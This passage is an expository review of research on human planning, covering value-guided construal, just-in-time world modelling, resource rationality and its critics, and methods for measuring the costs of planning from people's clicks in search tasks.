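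In a third experiment, people could click anywhere. They worked backwards when the large rewards were at the end, but otherwise preferred to search forwards. When rewards were equal-sized throughout, 92% of their clicks were on locations reachable from the start or from a location they had already uncovered, compared with 76% for the optimal model. This preference hardly hurt their performance, because a planner who only searches forwards does almost as well as the optimal model on that map.

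The last experiment replaced the spider with a road trip. People acted as travel agents and typed city names to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted these searches best, but only after the researchers added a preference for searching forwards. Without it, breadth-first search predicted them better. Overall, the optimal model did better than the combinations of simpler rules in seven of the eight environments tested.

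Nobody yet knows how people come so close to the optimal strategy. The map in the first experiment had 17 locations but more than four billion possible states of knowledge about them, so players could hardly have calculated the value of every look. The one-step rule, an obvious shortcut, earned less than people did and generally predicted their clicks poorly. Players may have learned good strategies from practice and immediate feedback, which everyday planning often lacks. The task also kept every uncovered reward on the screen. Someone planning in her head has to remember what she has worked out, which could change what she thinks about and when she stops.

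### What makes people plan further ahead?

In other studies, people plan in their heads, and how much they plan also varies with the situation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this work.

Huys and co-workers (2012) gave people a series of choices between two moves, each of which won or lost money. The best route sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger gain. People considered several routes but often stopped exploring a route once it led to a large loss. This is called pruning, and it saves effort, but in this task it could make people miss the best route.

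Time pressure also reduces planning depth. Keramati and colleagues (2016) explain this with their plan-until-habit model, in which a person imagines the next few steps and then uses past experience to estimate how good the resulting situation is. Looking further ahead makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer, so someone in a hurry switches to habit sooner. In a different task, people who had to trace a rewarding path through a pattern of discs scrolling down a screen coped by looking less far ahead or updating their plans less often, rather than by calculating less precisely.

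Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied expertise using a game like noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 10¹⁶ positions, too many for anyone to search exhaustively. The researchers fitted a model of best-first search to people's moves and found that experts planned further ahead than novices. Experts also overlooked fewer features of the board, so a weak move can come from missing a feature already on the board as well as from shallow search. The estimates of depth depend on the model's accuracy, because nobody observed the search itself.

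The evidence on chess expertise is more mixed. When Adriaan de Groot asked players in the 1940s to describe their thoughts as they chose a move, strong and weaker players seemed to search in much the same way. Some later studies found differences, and researchers still disagree about how much of an expert's advantage comes from deeper search and how much from recognising familiar patterns.

Chess has also been used to test whether people think longer when thinking is more useful. Researchers took positions from more than 12 million online games and used a chess program to estimate how much better a move would be after a deep search than after a shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where the difference was larger, and stronger players did this more. This is what the value of computation predicts, although people would not always gain a lot from searching in the positions where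 a chess program does.

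## How should an agent decide which details of a task to consider?

The players in the spider game chose which rewards to look at, but they always had the whole map in front of them. Outside the laboratory, people also simplify the map. Someone choosing a walking route doesn't consider every street, crossing and set of roadworks. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model of this simplification called value-guided construal. A construal is a version of the task that keeps some details and drops the rest. The best construal leads to a good plan and contains no more than that plan needs.

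### From details to a plan

In this model, a detail is a cause and its effect, such as walking into a couch and being stopped by it. Each detail is a function φᵢ(s′ | s, a) that gives a probability to every outcome s′ of taking action a in state s. A construal c is a subset of these details, which the agent combines by multiplying them:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(s′ | s, a), over all details i in c

Because of the multiplication, any one detail can rule out an outcome. In a maze, one detail is that pressing an arrow key moves the agent one square, with a tiny chance that it stays put. Another is that a wall blocks the next square. If the construal includes both, the wall rules out moving, so the agent expects to stay put. If the construal leaves out the wall, the agent expects to walk through it.

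The agent finds the best policy for this simplified task, π_c, and then follows it in the real task, where the wall still exists. The value of the construal is therefore

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − k|c|

where VOR stands for "value of representation", U(π_c) is the return that the policy earns in the real task, |c| is the number of details in the construal, and k is the cost of considering each one. Ho and colleagues set k to 1, which is also what each step costs in their mazes.

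The agent usually picks a construal with a high value, but not always the highest:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The smaller α is, the more reliably the agent picks the best construal. The formula is the same as in the Boltzmann model, but the randomness is in what the agent considers. Once the agent has a construal, it plans perfectly within that construal. It can therefore make the same serious error every time if the construal leaves out whatever makes the action a bad choice.

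### An example with three obstacles

Suppose the walker has a train to catch, and each minute of walking subtracts 1 from her reward. There are four routes to the station:

| Route | Minutes if clear | Obstacle | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 10 | Street market | 20 |
| Park | 12 | Mud | 15 |
| Canal path | 13 | None | 13 |
| Ring road | 18 | Roadworks | 23 |

If she considers no obstacles, she takes the high street, and the walk takes 20 minutes. If she considers only the market, she walks through the park, expecting it to take 12 minutes, but it takes 15. If she considers the market and the mud, she takes the canal path. Adding the roadworks to any construal never changes her route, so it only adds to the cost. The next table gives the value of each useful construal at three costs per detail, with the best value for each cost in bold.

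| Details considered | Route taken | Return | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 3 | Value at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High street | −20 | −20 | −20 | **−20** |
| Market | Park | −15 | −16 | **−18** | −21 |
| Mud | High street | −20 | −21 | −23 | −26 |
| Market and mud | Canal path | −13 | **−15** | −19 | −25 |
| All three | Canal path | −13 | −16 | −22 | −31 |

She should leave out the roadworks when k is above 0, the mud when k is above 2, and the market when k is above 5. The value of a detail also depends on which other details are in the construal. Considering the mud saves her two minutes if she is already considering the market, but saves nothing otherwise, because she would take the high street anyway.

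With k = 1 and α = 1, she has a 99% chance of considering the market, a 73% chance of considering the mud and a 27% chance of considering the roadworks. Ho and colleagues used α = 0.1. With that value, she would choose the best construal more than 99.9% of the time.

At k = 3, she walks through the mud although the canal path is two minutes faster. An observer who assumes she considered everything would conclude that she likes the park enough to spend two extra minutes on it.

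### Which obstacles do people remember?

Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same cross of black walls at its centre, plus seven blue obstacles that differed from maze to maze. People moved a dot to a goal with the arrow keys. Nobody can observe a construal directly, so the researchers assumed that people would be more aware of the obstacles in their construal and remember them better.

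In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers split the 84 obstacles by whether the model gave each more than a 50% chance of being in the construal, and separately by whether people's average awareness of it was above the middle of the scale. The two splits correlated at 0.52. The model also predicted awareness when the obstacles disappeared at the first step, which made people plan their whole route in advance.

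These ratings don't show whether people noticed an obstacle because it mattered to the plan or because they passed it. In a lecture, *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho illustrates the difference with a truck that blocks a distant bridge. A driver who takes another road because of the truck never goes near it. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles that affected the best route but were far from it.

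After each critical maze, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one where it had been. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled with each standard-deviation increase in the model's prediction. Two control groups answered the same questions without having planned. One group looked at the mazes for as long as the planners had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along the planners' routes. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers accounted for both control groups' memory.

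In two further experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles stayed hidden until a person pointed at them with the mouse. The model predicted which obstacles people looked at and for how long.

Ho and colleagues also compared the construal model with ten other predictors. Some came from search algorithms that plan with every obstacle but encounter some more often than others. Others measured distance, for example from the obstacle to the person's path. Ho and colleagues used a version of the construal model in which the agent can change its construal as it plans and is penalized only for the details it adds. They put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one at a time, and recorded how much worse the fit became. The table gives the increase in the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a measure of fit similar to the BIC.

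| What the researchers measured | Without construal | Without the most important other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance to path taken) |
| Awareness, before completing the route | 204 | 244 (distance to best path) |
| Correct recall, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance to path taken) |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 (distance to path taken) |
| Obstacles looked at, first mazes | 292 | 163 (distance to best path) |
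| Obstacles looked at, critical mazes | 181 | 94 (overlap with routes through an empty maze) |

In the first mazes, an obstacle's distance from the path predicted people's awareness of it better than construal did, probably because most obstacles that affect a route are also close to it. In the critical mazes, which separate the two explanations, construal was much more important. People seem to remember distant obstacles that affected their plans.

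### Does choosing a construal take more work than planning?

To find the best construal, Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for every subset of obstacles. For seven obstacles, that takes 128 plans, whereas someone who considered all seven would need only one. The walker has the same problem, because by the time she had worked out the values in the table, she would already know that the canal path was fastest and would not need a simpler version of the task.

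Ho and colleagues accept this. Their claim is about which details end up in a construal, and they say their procedure is not a model of the steps people go through. They leave the question of how people find good construals to later research. But if people can't calculate the best construal, they need a method that takes less computation and usually gets close to it.

In his lecture, Ho suggests a search that starts with an empty construal and tries small ones before larger ones. The walker would try each obstacle alone, find that only the market changes her route, and then try adding other obstacles to it. This saves effort if a good construal contains only a few details. She would still have to check each plan against the real task, but checking one plan takes less work than finding the best one. People might also learn from experience which kinds of detail tend to matter. Chen, Cheyette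 and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, object that such learning doesn't carry over easily to new tasks.

Chen and colleagues propose that people build the construal while they plan. In their "just-in-time" model, the agent starts with almost no obstacles in mind and makes a quick plan. It then imagines following the plan and checks each step against the scene in front of it. When an obstacle is in the way, the agent adds it to the construal and plans again from there. It gradually forgets obstacles that it hasn't needed for a while.

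Suppose the walker has a map that marks the obstacles. She imagines walking along the high street, notices the market and switches to the park. There she notices the mud and switches to the canal path, which is clear. She has considered the market and the mud without comparing any construals, and she has never thought about the ring road. If she had thought of the canal path first, she would not have needed to consider any obstacles. However, this model does not include the effort of considering each detail, so she would consider the mud even if doing so took more effort than the two minutes it saves are worth.

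Chen and colleagues compared the two models on 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each model by the value of its route minus penalties for searching and for remembering obstacles. The just-in-time model scored best under most assumptions about these penalties, and it stored fewer obstacles on average. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for searching and a small one for remembering. When the penalty for searching was large and the penalty for remembering was small, including every obstacle scored best.

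They then returned to the data from Ho and colleagues' experiments. For recall in the critical mazes, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, and those of value-guided construal at 0.93. The difference was much larger in the two experiments with hidden obstacles, where the just-in-time model's correlations were 0.88 and 0.95 and value-guided construal's were 0.65 and 0.74. But those experiments favour a model that discovers obstacles as it goes along, because people in them could not see any obstacles until they pointed at them.

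In a stronger test with a different task, people watched a ball suspended above obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but did not affect which bucket it landed in. Others had a large effect on where it landed, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts that people will ignore the first kind and remember the second. The just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first kind, because the imagined ball hits them more often. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

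This is good evidence that people represent what they come across in imagination, even when it turns out not to matter. It is less direct evidence about planning, because people predicted where a ball would go rather than choosing a route. The just-in-time model also depends on the scene staying visible and on obstacles mattering only at close range. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to rely partly on what they already know, such as useful landmarks in their home town.

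### Keeping a construal that no longer works

People can also hold on to a construal after the task has changed. In the 1940s, Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people missed this because they thought of the box only as a container. Psychologists call this functional fixedness.

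Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain it by the cost of representing details, as in the earlier model, and the cost of switching from one kind of representation to another. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Ho compares this switch to the effort of changing between languages.

They tested the explanation with mazes made of notched blocks. A person could treat each block as solid, which is simpler, or keep track of the notches. The notches were not much use in the early mazes, but some of them provided shortcuts in later ones. People tended to ignore the notches at first, and often kept ignoring them when the notches would have helped.

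According to Ho's lecture, the 377 people in the first study completed twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. The kind of training they received strongly affected how they handled the test mazes, though this effect weakened slightly as they completed more of them. A model with both costs best explained their choices. Across this study and a second one with 294 people, the model accounted for good and bad routes and for how long people took.

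It can be rational to keep an outdated construal. Suppose a notch saves two steps in each maze, keeping track of notches takes effort equivalent to one step per maze, and switching to the more detailed construal takes a one-time effort equivalent to three steps. After the switch, the agent gains the equivalent of one step per maze. It should therefore switch if eight mazes remain, for a net gain of five steps, but keep ignoring the notches if only two remain. An agent that considered only the current maze would never switch, however many remained.

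Someone who hadn't noticed that the notches were now useful would also keep ignoring them, even if switching took no effort. The routes alone cannot rule this out, so the timing data are important additional evidence.

### How attention affects the construal

The formula for VOR subtracts the same amount for every detail. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues found in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2025) that a detail's location also matters. They reanalysed the awareness ratings from Ho and colleagues' first two experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people had six seconds to plan a route while keeping their eyes on the centre of the maze. An eye tracker confirmed that they mostly did.

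People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours and less aware of obstacles far away. This was still true after the researchers controlled for how relevant each obstacle was to the route. Attention seems to spread from an important obstacle to whatever is next to it.

People's construals were closest to the model's when most of the relevant obstacles were on the same side of the maze, left or right. People also finished these mazes faster and kept closer to the best path. Some people regularly concentrated on one side even when the relevant obstacles were on both, and those who did this in one set of mazes tended to do it in the other (correlation of 0.88).

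The researchers added a "spotlight" to value-guided construal by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours within three squares. This improved the BIC by 85, 203 and 71 points in the three sets of data. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. In the other mazes, the spotlight made the fit 42 points worse. Fitting the spotlight's width to each person improved the predictions much further, although each person completed few trials and the method could not determine a width for seven of the 35 people.

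People finished faster on trials where their awareness ratings differed more from the model's predictions, which fits poorly with the idea that the model describes the best way to simplify a maze. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other factors, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both what people represent and how fast they move. Almost everyone solved the mazes easily, so performance also had little room to vary.

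Attention and past experience can both enter the model as biases towards certain construals. Banerjee and colleagues do this by adding a term to the rule for choosing one:

P(c | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, c) + H(s, c))

H is higher for construals that the agent is inclined to form regardless of their usefulness. A construal that includes a bright orange traffic cone could have a high H because the cone is hard to miss. One that includes ice on the road might have a higher H for someone who learned to drive in North Dakota than for someone from southern California. The Californian may drive straight over an icy patch out of habit, because ignoring ice worked well at home, even if paying attention to it would now be well worth the effort.

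## Do people really spend thought economically, and could the claim be refuted?

A modeller can explain the driver who ignores ice by adding a term for habit, and the walker who ignores the side streets by assuming that thinking takes her a lot of effort. If modellers can always add another term, no behaviour could count against the idea that people spend thought economically. Several researchers raised versions of this worry in commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published alongside Lieder and Griffiths' article and a reply.

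### Can a freely chosen cost explain anything?

Suppose the walker passes the side streets without working out where they lead, although working it out would have gained her 1 on average. An observer can call this optimal by setting her penalty for thinking above 1. Had she stopped to think, the observer could have called that optimal too, by setting the penalty below 1. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev makes the same complaint about laboratory studies, where researchers can keep adjusting the limits until behaviour looks close to rational. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus add that the brain's structure constrains everything it does, so calling behaviour optimal within those constraints can be meaningless.

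However, a second choice by the same walker can rule out every fixed cost of thinking. Suppose she stops to think when the expected gain is 1, but not when the values have doubled and the gain is 2. The first choice requires a cost of at most 1, and the second a cost of at least 2. People's choices vary, so a real test would need many such pairs. An observer could still say that she was more tired the second time, but would need evidence of tiredness other than the choice itself.

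Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should take the limits from independent measurements, such as tests of processing speed or memory. Without those measurements, a researcher can estimate the limits from behaviour, but should then judge the model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They concede that mental limits are still hard to measure, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. Rahnev wants a stricter test, in which the researcher fixes every limit for each person in advance, and says very few papers do this.

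Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs suggest allowing only one kind of limit, the amount of information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths object that a shortage of time is not the same as a shortage of memory. The difference matters to an observer because more time would help the walker if she were short of it, but might not if she kept forgetting which streets she had ruled out.

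In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, the study of 12 million games, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) found that players thought longer when a deeper search would improve their move. Because chess players who run out of time lose, the researchers could also measure how much using time hurts a player, which most earlier studies had assumed. A simple model with this measured value reproduced the general pattern of players' thinking times, though not its exact size. This is better evidence than a model that is free to adjust that value to fit the data, but Russek and colleagues also cite studies of simpler decisions that challenge the idea that people balance accuracy against time.

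### Does deciding how much to think take thought too?

If the walker has to work out how much to think, she also has to work out how much to think about that, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths answer that she already has a good procedure from evolution and learning, but Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out that this leaves the learning unexplained. To recognise the best procedure for her surroundings, she would have to know how often different situations arise. She can't learn this for certain from any finite amount of experience, and the surroundings may change while she is learning.

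Lieder and Griffiths allow for this by defining the best procedure relative to what a person has been able to learn. They also expect people to use rules of thumb to choose between rules of thumb, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes think too little or too much. A procedure that works well on average can still fail badly in a particular case. This is their answer to Davis and Marcus, who cite drunk drivers and people who have died taking selfies.

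The answer is reasonable, but it makes the general claim much harder to test. Rahnev argues that a strict test would require describing every environment that a person and their ancestors have faced. Lieder and Griffiths add to the difficulty by suggesting that human memory may be suited to the environments in which it evolved rather than to modern life.

They say people are likely to fall short of resource-rational thinking in new surroundings, in rare situations, when little depends on the outcome, and when many ways of thinking work about equally well. They also cite evidence that people get closer to it as they learn about a new environment. An observer should therefore rely on the model more for a commuter than for a tourist. But commuters also have habits, which can look like economical choices.

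### Could fixed rules or habits explain the same behaviour?

Someone who takes the first option that is good enough may be following a fixed rule, but Caplin and co-workers showed that this behavior can also be optimal when information takes effort to gather, provided that the person adjusts what counts as good enough. Researchers who study ecological rationality, such as Gerd Gigerenzer, explain simple rules by how well they suit natural environments, without assuming that anyone weighs the effort of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths see their own approach as an unusual version of ecological rationality. They expect that the best procedure will often be a simple rule, and offer a way to derive it. Marcus instead explains many of the mind's rules as accidents of evolutionary history.

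Changing the task can help separate these accounts, because a fixed rule should stay the same across tasks. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked people to trace a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where people had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each path, up to the first backtrack, with eight simulated planners that looked one to eight gems ahead.

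In each group of puzzles, the planner that matched people best was the one with the smallest depth that could solve them. If people had always looked equally far ahead, the same planner would have matched them best in every group, so the result counts against a single fixed depth, at least for the 65 people analysed (of 160 recruited), who tried nearly all the puzzles. It doesn't show that they weighed the effort of planning, because a player who looked one gem further whenever her plan reached a dead end might produce the same result.

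Habits are harder to rule out, because a modeller can make a habit look economical by adding a penalty for changing it, as Ho and colleagues did for rigid construals. The penalty is convincing only if it also predicts when people will change.

### Optimal, limited and simple planners on a farm

Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, compared several kinds of planner directly. People managed a farm on an alien planet and had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm's condition to target values. In each round they could change inputs such as nutrients and pesticides, each of which could affect several measures. The screen showed all of these effects. The score, which was better when lower, was

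score = √(d² + 0.01 Σ xₜ²)

where d is the final distance from the target and xₜ is the total size of the changes in round t. Squaring the changes makes it better to spread them out. One change of 20 adds 4 to the sum under the root, while two changes of 10 add only 2.

The optimal planner worked out the best changes for all ten rounds. The limited-planning model considered only the next round and moved straight towards the target. The limited-attention model planned all ten rounds but could ignore some of the effects. It chose which to consider by minimising

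score of the resulting plan + k × number of effects considered

which is the same trade-off as in value-guided construal. Two further models combined both limits, one by considering each effect fully or not at all, and the other by allowing partial attention. For comparison, one simple model changed randomly chosen inputs in a helpful direction, and another did nothing.

Prystawski and colleagues recruited 180 people and analysed the 111 who passed the attention checks and didn't report misunderstanding the task. They fitted every model to each person separately, allowing for noise in the size and direction of the changes. For each model, the table shows the estimated share of people it explains best and its median score in simulations.

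| Model | Share of people | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1% | 4.7 |
| Limited attention | 27% | 94.4 |
| Limited planning | 36% | 126.7 |
| Both limits, all-or-nothing attention | 17% | 164.6 |
| Both limits, partial attention | 12% | 263.0 |
| Random helpful changes | 5% | 459.9 |
| No changes | 2% | 514.8 |

People's median score was 116, about 25 times the optimal planner's. The four models with limits account for 92% of people in the table. A separate analysis that treated these models as one family put their combined share above 97%.

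The researchers also tested three predictions. As the limited-attention models predicted, people typically changed two inputs at a time, although the best strategy was to change four. The size of their changes varied much more between rounds than the optimal planner's did, as the limited-planning models predicted. The third prediction failed. The model with both limits and all-or-nothing attention predicted scores of 138 in the easier situations and 170 in the others, but people scored about 117 in both.

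This is strong evidence against perfect planning, even with random error added, though that error was not Boltzmann noise. It is weaker evidence that people spend thought economically. The two simple models were poor competitors, since few people would do nothing or change inputs nearly at random. The most successful model is an old rule of thumb from research on problem solving, which always looks one round ahead without weighing the mental effort of looking further. The limited-attention models do weigh mental effort, but the researchers estimated how much it mattered from the same behaviour they were explaining. A better test would measure this separately, or include a serious rule of thumb that ignores effort.

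### Where people think too much or too little

People sometimes depart from economical thinking even when a model accounts for the time and effort of thinking. In experiments where people judge which way most of a set of dots is moving, researchers can calculate how long people should watch to earn the most per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people watch for too long. In the spider game, by contrast, people stopped too early more often than too late. People may watch the dots longer because they also care about being right, but unless someone measured how much they care, this explanation would add another free parameter to the model.

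Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe errors that a shortage of thought doesn't seem to explain. People lift a 250-gram box alone, then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes, and report that the single box felt heavier than all three together. Lieder and Griffiths reply with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, adjust both towards typical values, and multiply them to estimate weight. The model reproduces the illusion using people's expectations about boxes rather than a need to save thought, so it does little to support the claim that people spend thought economically.

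A recent study of planning gives evidence on both sides. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, had 300 people move down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. Each chest had a number from 1 to 9 on it, which normally showed how many points it held. The researchers added randomness in three ways, each with a different group of 100 people:

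- Some chests ignored their labels and gave a random number of points.
- The numbers on chests further down could change after each move.
- The game sometimes reversed the player's choice of left or right.

Planning is worth less when outcomes are more random, so an economical planner should do less of it. In all three groups, people took less time over their first choice as randomness increased. The fitted trends imply that this time fell by a third to a half from the least random level to the most random. Simulations of an agent that trades reward against effort showed a change in the same direction. However, the response-time analysis was exploratory, and time measures planning only indirectly.

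People's choices fitted the theory less well. In the models that predicted them best, people looked only a limited number of steps ahead and treated the tree as if nothing in it were random. As randomness increased, they followed these simplified values less consistently. They still tended to choose higher numbers when outcomes were completely random, even though the numbers could not help them. Lei and colleagues suggest that people may first choose a simple way of planning and then adjust how much effort they put into it. That could explain why they ignored moderate randomness, but when outcomes were completely random, pressing either button without reading the numbers would have earned just as much for less effort.

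### A description of people or a standard for them?

Resource rationality can describe how people think or set a standard for how they ought to think. Rahnev says that Lieder and Griffiths present it as a research method but sometimes write as if people were resource-rational. He compares the method to studying someone who runs a kilometre. The runner probably won't choose the best possible pace, but measuring how quickly her muscles tire still helps a researcher understand her running.

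Lieder and Griffiths agree in their reply that successful models can show that the assumption is useful but cannot prove it true. Data can refute a particular model with a stated cost, and the farm model did fail on the easier situations. But the general assumption is a way of generating such models, so researchers would drop it only if it stopped producing good ones.

Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rationality as a method but not as a standard of rationality. He asks why anyone ought to think this way, and what would count as an error. Philosophers defend ordinary expected-utility theory by arguing, for example, that someone with inconsistent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. It isn't obvious that such arguments still work once the theory accounts for the time and effort of thinking.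 A standard that lets people use rules of thumb to choose rules of thumb also needs to specify how close to the best is close enough.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that expected-utility theory justifies the standard, because a resource-rational mind gets as much utility in the long run as its limits allow. They would judge a person only relative to her own goals, limits and surroundings. Colombo's question about how close is close enough remains open, and they suggest extending the theory to cover how people choose between procedures.

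### What an observer needs

An observer who wants to know the walker's taste in coffee has to assume something about how she plans, because later work proves that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from planning. The assumption has to give roughly the right probability to what she does under each possible goal, but the observer doesn't have to decide whether she ought to have thought harder. The best models in Lei and colleagues' study could therefore be useful here, even though the people they describe ignore randomness and sometimes waste effort.

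An observer can draw the right inference even from a false theory of how people plan. In the café example, half of the walkers with ordinary taste passed the side streets because thinking took too much effort. If half of them passed out of habit instead, the likelihood would still be 0.5, and the observer's belief in unusual taste would still rise from 10% to 18%.

The two explanations make different predictions if the value of everything doubles. Under the resource-rational model, every walker with ordinary taste then stops to think and finds the near café, so an observer who uses that model will be certain that anyone who walks past has unusual taste. If the cause is really habit, half of the walkers with ordinary taste still go past, and the probability that someone who walks past has unusual taste is still 18%. Before relying on the model where the stakes are different, the observer should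 check whether walkers whose tastes are already known change their behaviour as it predicts.

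## Can an observer measure what planning costs a person?

In the café example, the observer had to guess how much effort thinking took the walker. Depending on that guess, the observer put the probability that she had unusual taste at 18% or 69%. Her route does little to improve the guess, because it shows at most whether the effort of thinking outweighed the benefit she would have gained from it. An observer who could also see which streets she looked up on her phone before setting off would have much more evidence.

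Felso and co-workers took this approach with the spider game in *Measuring the costs of planning* (2020), and Felso developed it further in a 2024 dissertation. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers rewards from behavior, but here the observer already knows what every outcome in the game is worth. The observer watches which amounts a player uncovers and infers how much each look costs her.

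### Clicks as evidence

In the version of the game where the largest amounts are at the end, suppose a player uncovers one final-step reward, finds 24, and stops. Her look was worth 18 on average, and another would have been worth 6. If she planned one look at a time and made no errors, a final-step look must cost her between 6 and 18, including the $1 fee. An observer who saw only her route could not infer this range, because she might have reached the 24 by luck or after uncovering every amount on the map.

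Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they studied how people choose between things like apartments. As Jain and colleagues recount, many ways of deciding lead to the same choice, and people's descriptions of their own thinking can be incomplete or wrong. The psychologists therefore hid the rents, sizes and locations, and recorded which ones people uncovered. Researchers call this process tracing. Callaway and colleagues used it in the spider game to distinguish between models of planning, even when the models predicted the same final decision. The main drawback is that having to click for information may change how people decide.

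Jain and colleagues use the clicks to work out which of 79 strategies a player most likely followed in each game. The strategy describes how she searched but not why. Felso's method is meant to explain the search using five costs whose weights differ from person to person.

| Cost | Amount added to a look, before weighting | Effect of a high weight |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1, 2 or 3, for the first, second or final step | Fewer looks far ahead |
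| Effort | 1 for any look | Fewer looks of any kind |
| Distance | How far the cursor travels from the last click | Looks close together on the screen |
| Non-forward search | 1, unless the player has already uncovered the location before it | Looks that work outwards from the start |
| Non-backward search | 1, unless the location is at the end or the player has uncovered one after it | Looks that work back from the end |

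The model subtracts these weighted costs from the one-step value of computation. The player then chooses between looking somewhere and stopping according to

P(c | b) ∝ exp(Q̂(b, c) / τ)

where Q̂ is the estimated value of option c given her beliefs b, and τ, the temperature, measures how random her choices are. It works like the β of the Boltzmann model turned upside down, so a higher τ means more randomness.

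To estimate a player's weights, Felso's program tries six values from 0 to 10 for each weight and four temperatures from 0.1 to 100, or 31,104 combinations. For each one, it multiplies the probabilities of everything the player did, and the combination with the highest product is the estimate. The program starts by giving every combination equal probability, so it can also calculate the probability of each value of a single weight and a range that contains the true value with 95% probability.

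The one-step approximation may bias these estimates. Someone who plans several looks together will sometimes take a look that isn't worth its cost on its own. An observer who assumes she plans one look at a time will conclude that looking costs her less than it does.

### Does a depth cost make people short-sighted?

On some maps, but not all, the model predicts that someone who finds it hard to think far ahead will consider only the near future. On the map with the largest amounts at the end, a first look gains 1.5 at the first step and 18 at the final step. With a depth weight of w and no other weights, the net value after the $1 fee is 0.5 − w at the first step and 17 − 3w at the final step.

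| Depth weight | First-step look | Final-step look | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 17 | Look at the final step |
| 2.5 | −2 | 9.5 | Look at the final step |
| 5 | −4.5 | 2 | Look at the final step |
| 7.5 | −7 | −5.5 | Don't look |
| 10 | −9.5 | −13 | Don't look |

A first-step look becomes better than a final-step look only when w is above 8.25, and at that point neither is worth making. A depth cost on this map therefore makes a player look less, and eventually not at all, but never makes the near rewards the best place to look. With random error, she sometimes looks there anyway. At a temperature of 10, raising the depth weight from 0 to 10 increases the chance that she starts with a first-step look from 8% to 27%, though a final-step look is still more likely, at 38%.

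The prediction is different on a map where every location holds −10, −5, 5 or 10. A first look gains 3.75 at any location, so its net value is 2.75 − w at the first step and 2.75 − 3w at the final step. When the weight w is 1, the player should look at the first step and ignore the last, so a depth cost does produce short-sighted planning on this map.

The player who stopped at 24 could have a depth weight of 2.5 or an effort weight of 7.5. Either weight lowers the value of looking at the final step by 7.5 and makes looking at any nearer step not worthwhile, so without random error, players with either weight would make identical clicks throughout the game. On the map with equal amounts, a player with the depth weight would still look at the first step, while one with the effort weight wouldn't look at all. An observer could tell which weight a person has by having them play both maps.

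### One model for everyone, or a different one for each person?

In Felso's first experiment, 122 people passed the instructions quiz and played 40 games on the map with the largest amounts at the end. Felso fitted the model to the last 20 games, when people should already have learned what the map contained and settled on a way of searching. About half of the people kept to one strategy throughout those 20 games.

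Felso compared 33 models, one for every combination of the five costs (including none) and one in which people clicked at random. When a single model had to fit everyone, the model with all five costs fit best, with a log Bayes factor of at least 156 over each alternative. A value of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1. The same model also fit best on data from 116 people who had played maps with equal amounts or with the largest amounts at the start.

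When each person could have a different model, the result was almost the reverse. Cursor distance alone best explained an estimated 19% of people, and effort alone 16%. The five-cost model best explained almost nobody. The analysis gave distance alone a probability of 15%, effort alone 13%, and the five-cost model 1%, which was about the same as the other models that explained nobody.

Both results can be right. Suppose half of a group mind only how far they move the mouse, and the other half mind only searching out of order. A model with one of these costs fits half the group well but loses 50 points on each person in the other half. A model with both costs fits everyone but loses 5 points per person for its extra weight. For one person from each half, the one-cost model loses 50 points in total and the two-cost model loses 10. The two-cost model therefore scores better when everyone has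 to share a model, even though each person is better described by the one-cost model that fits them.

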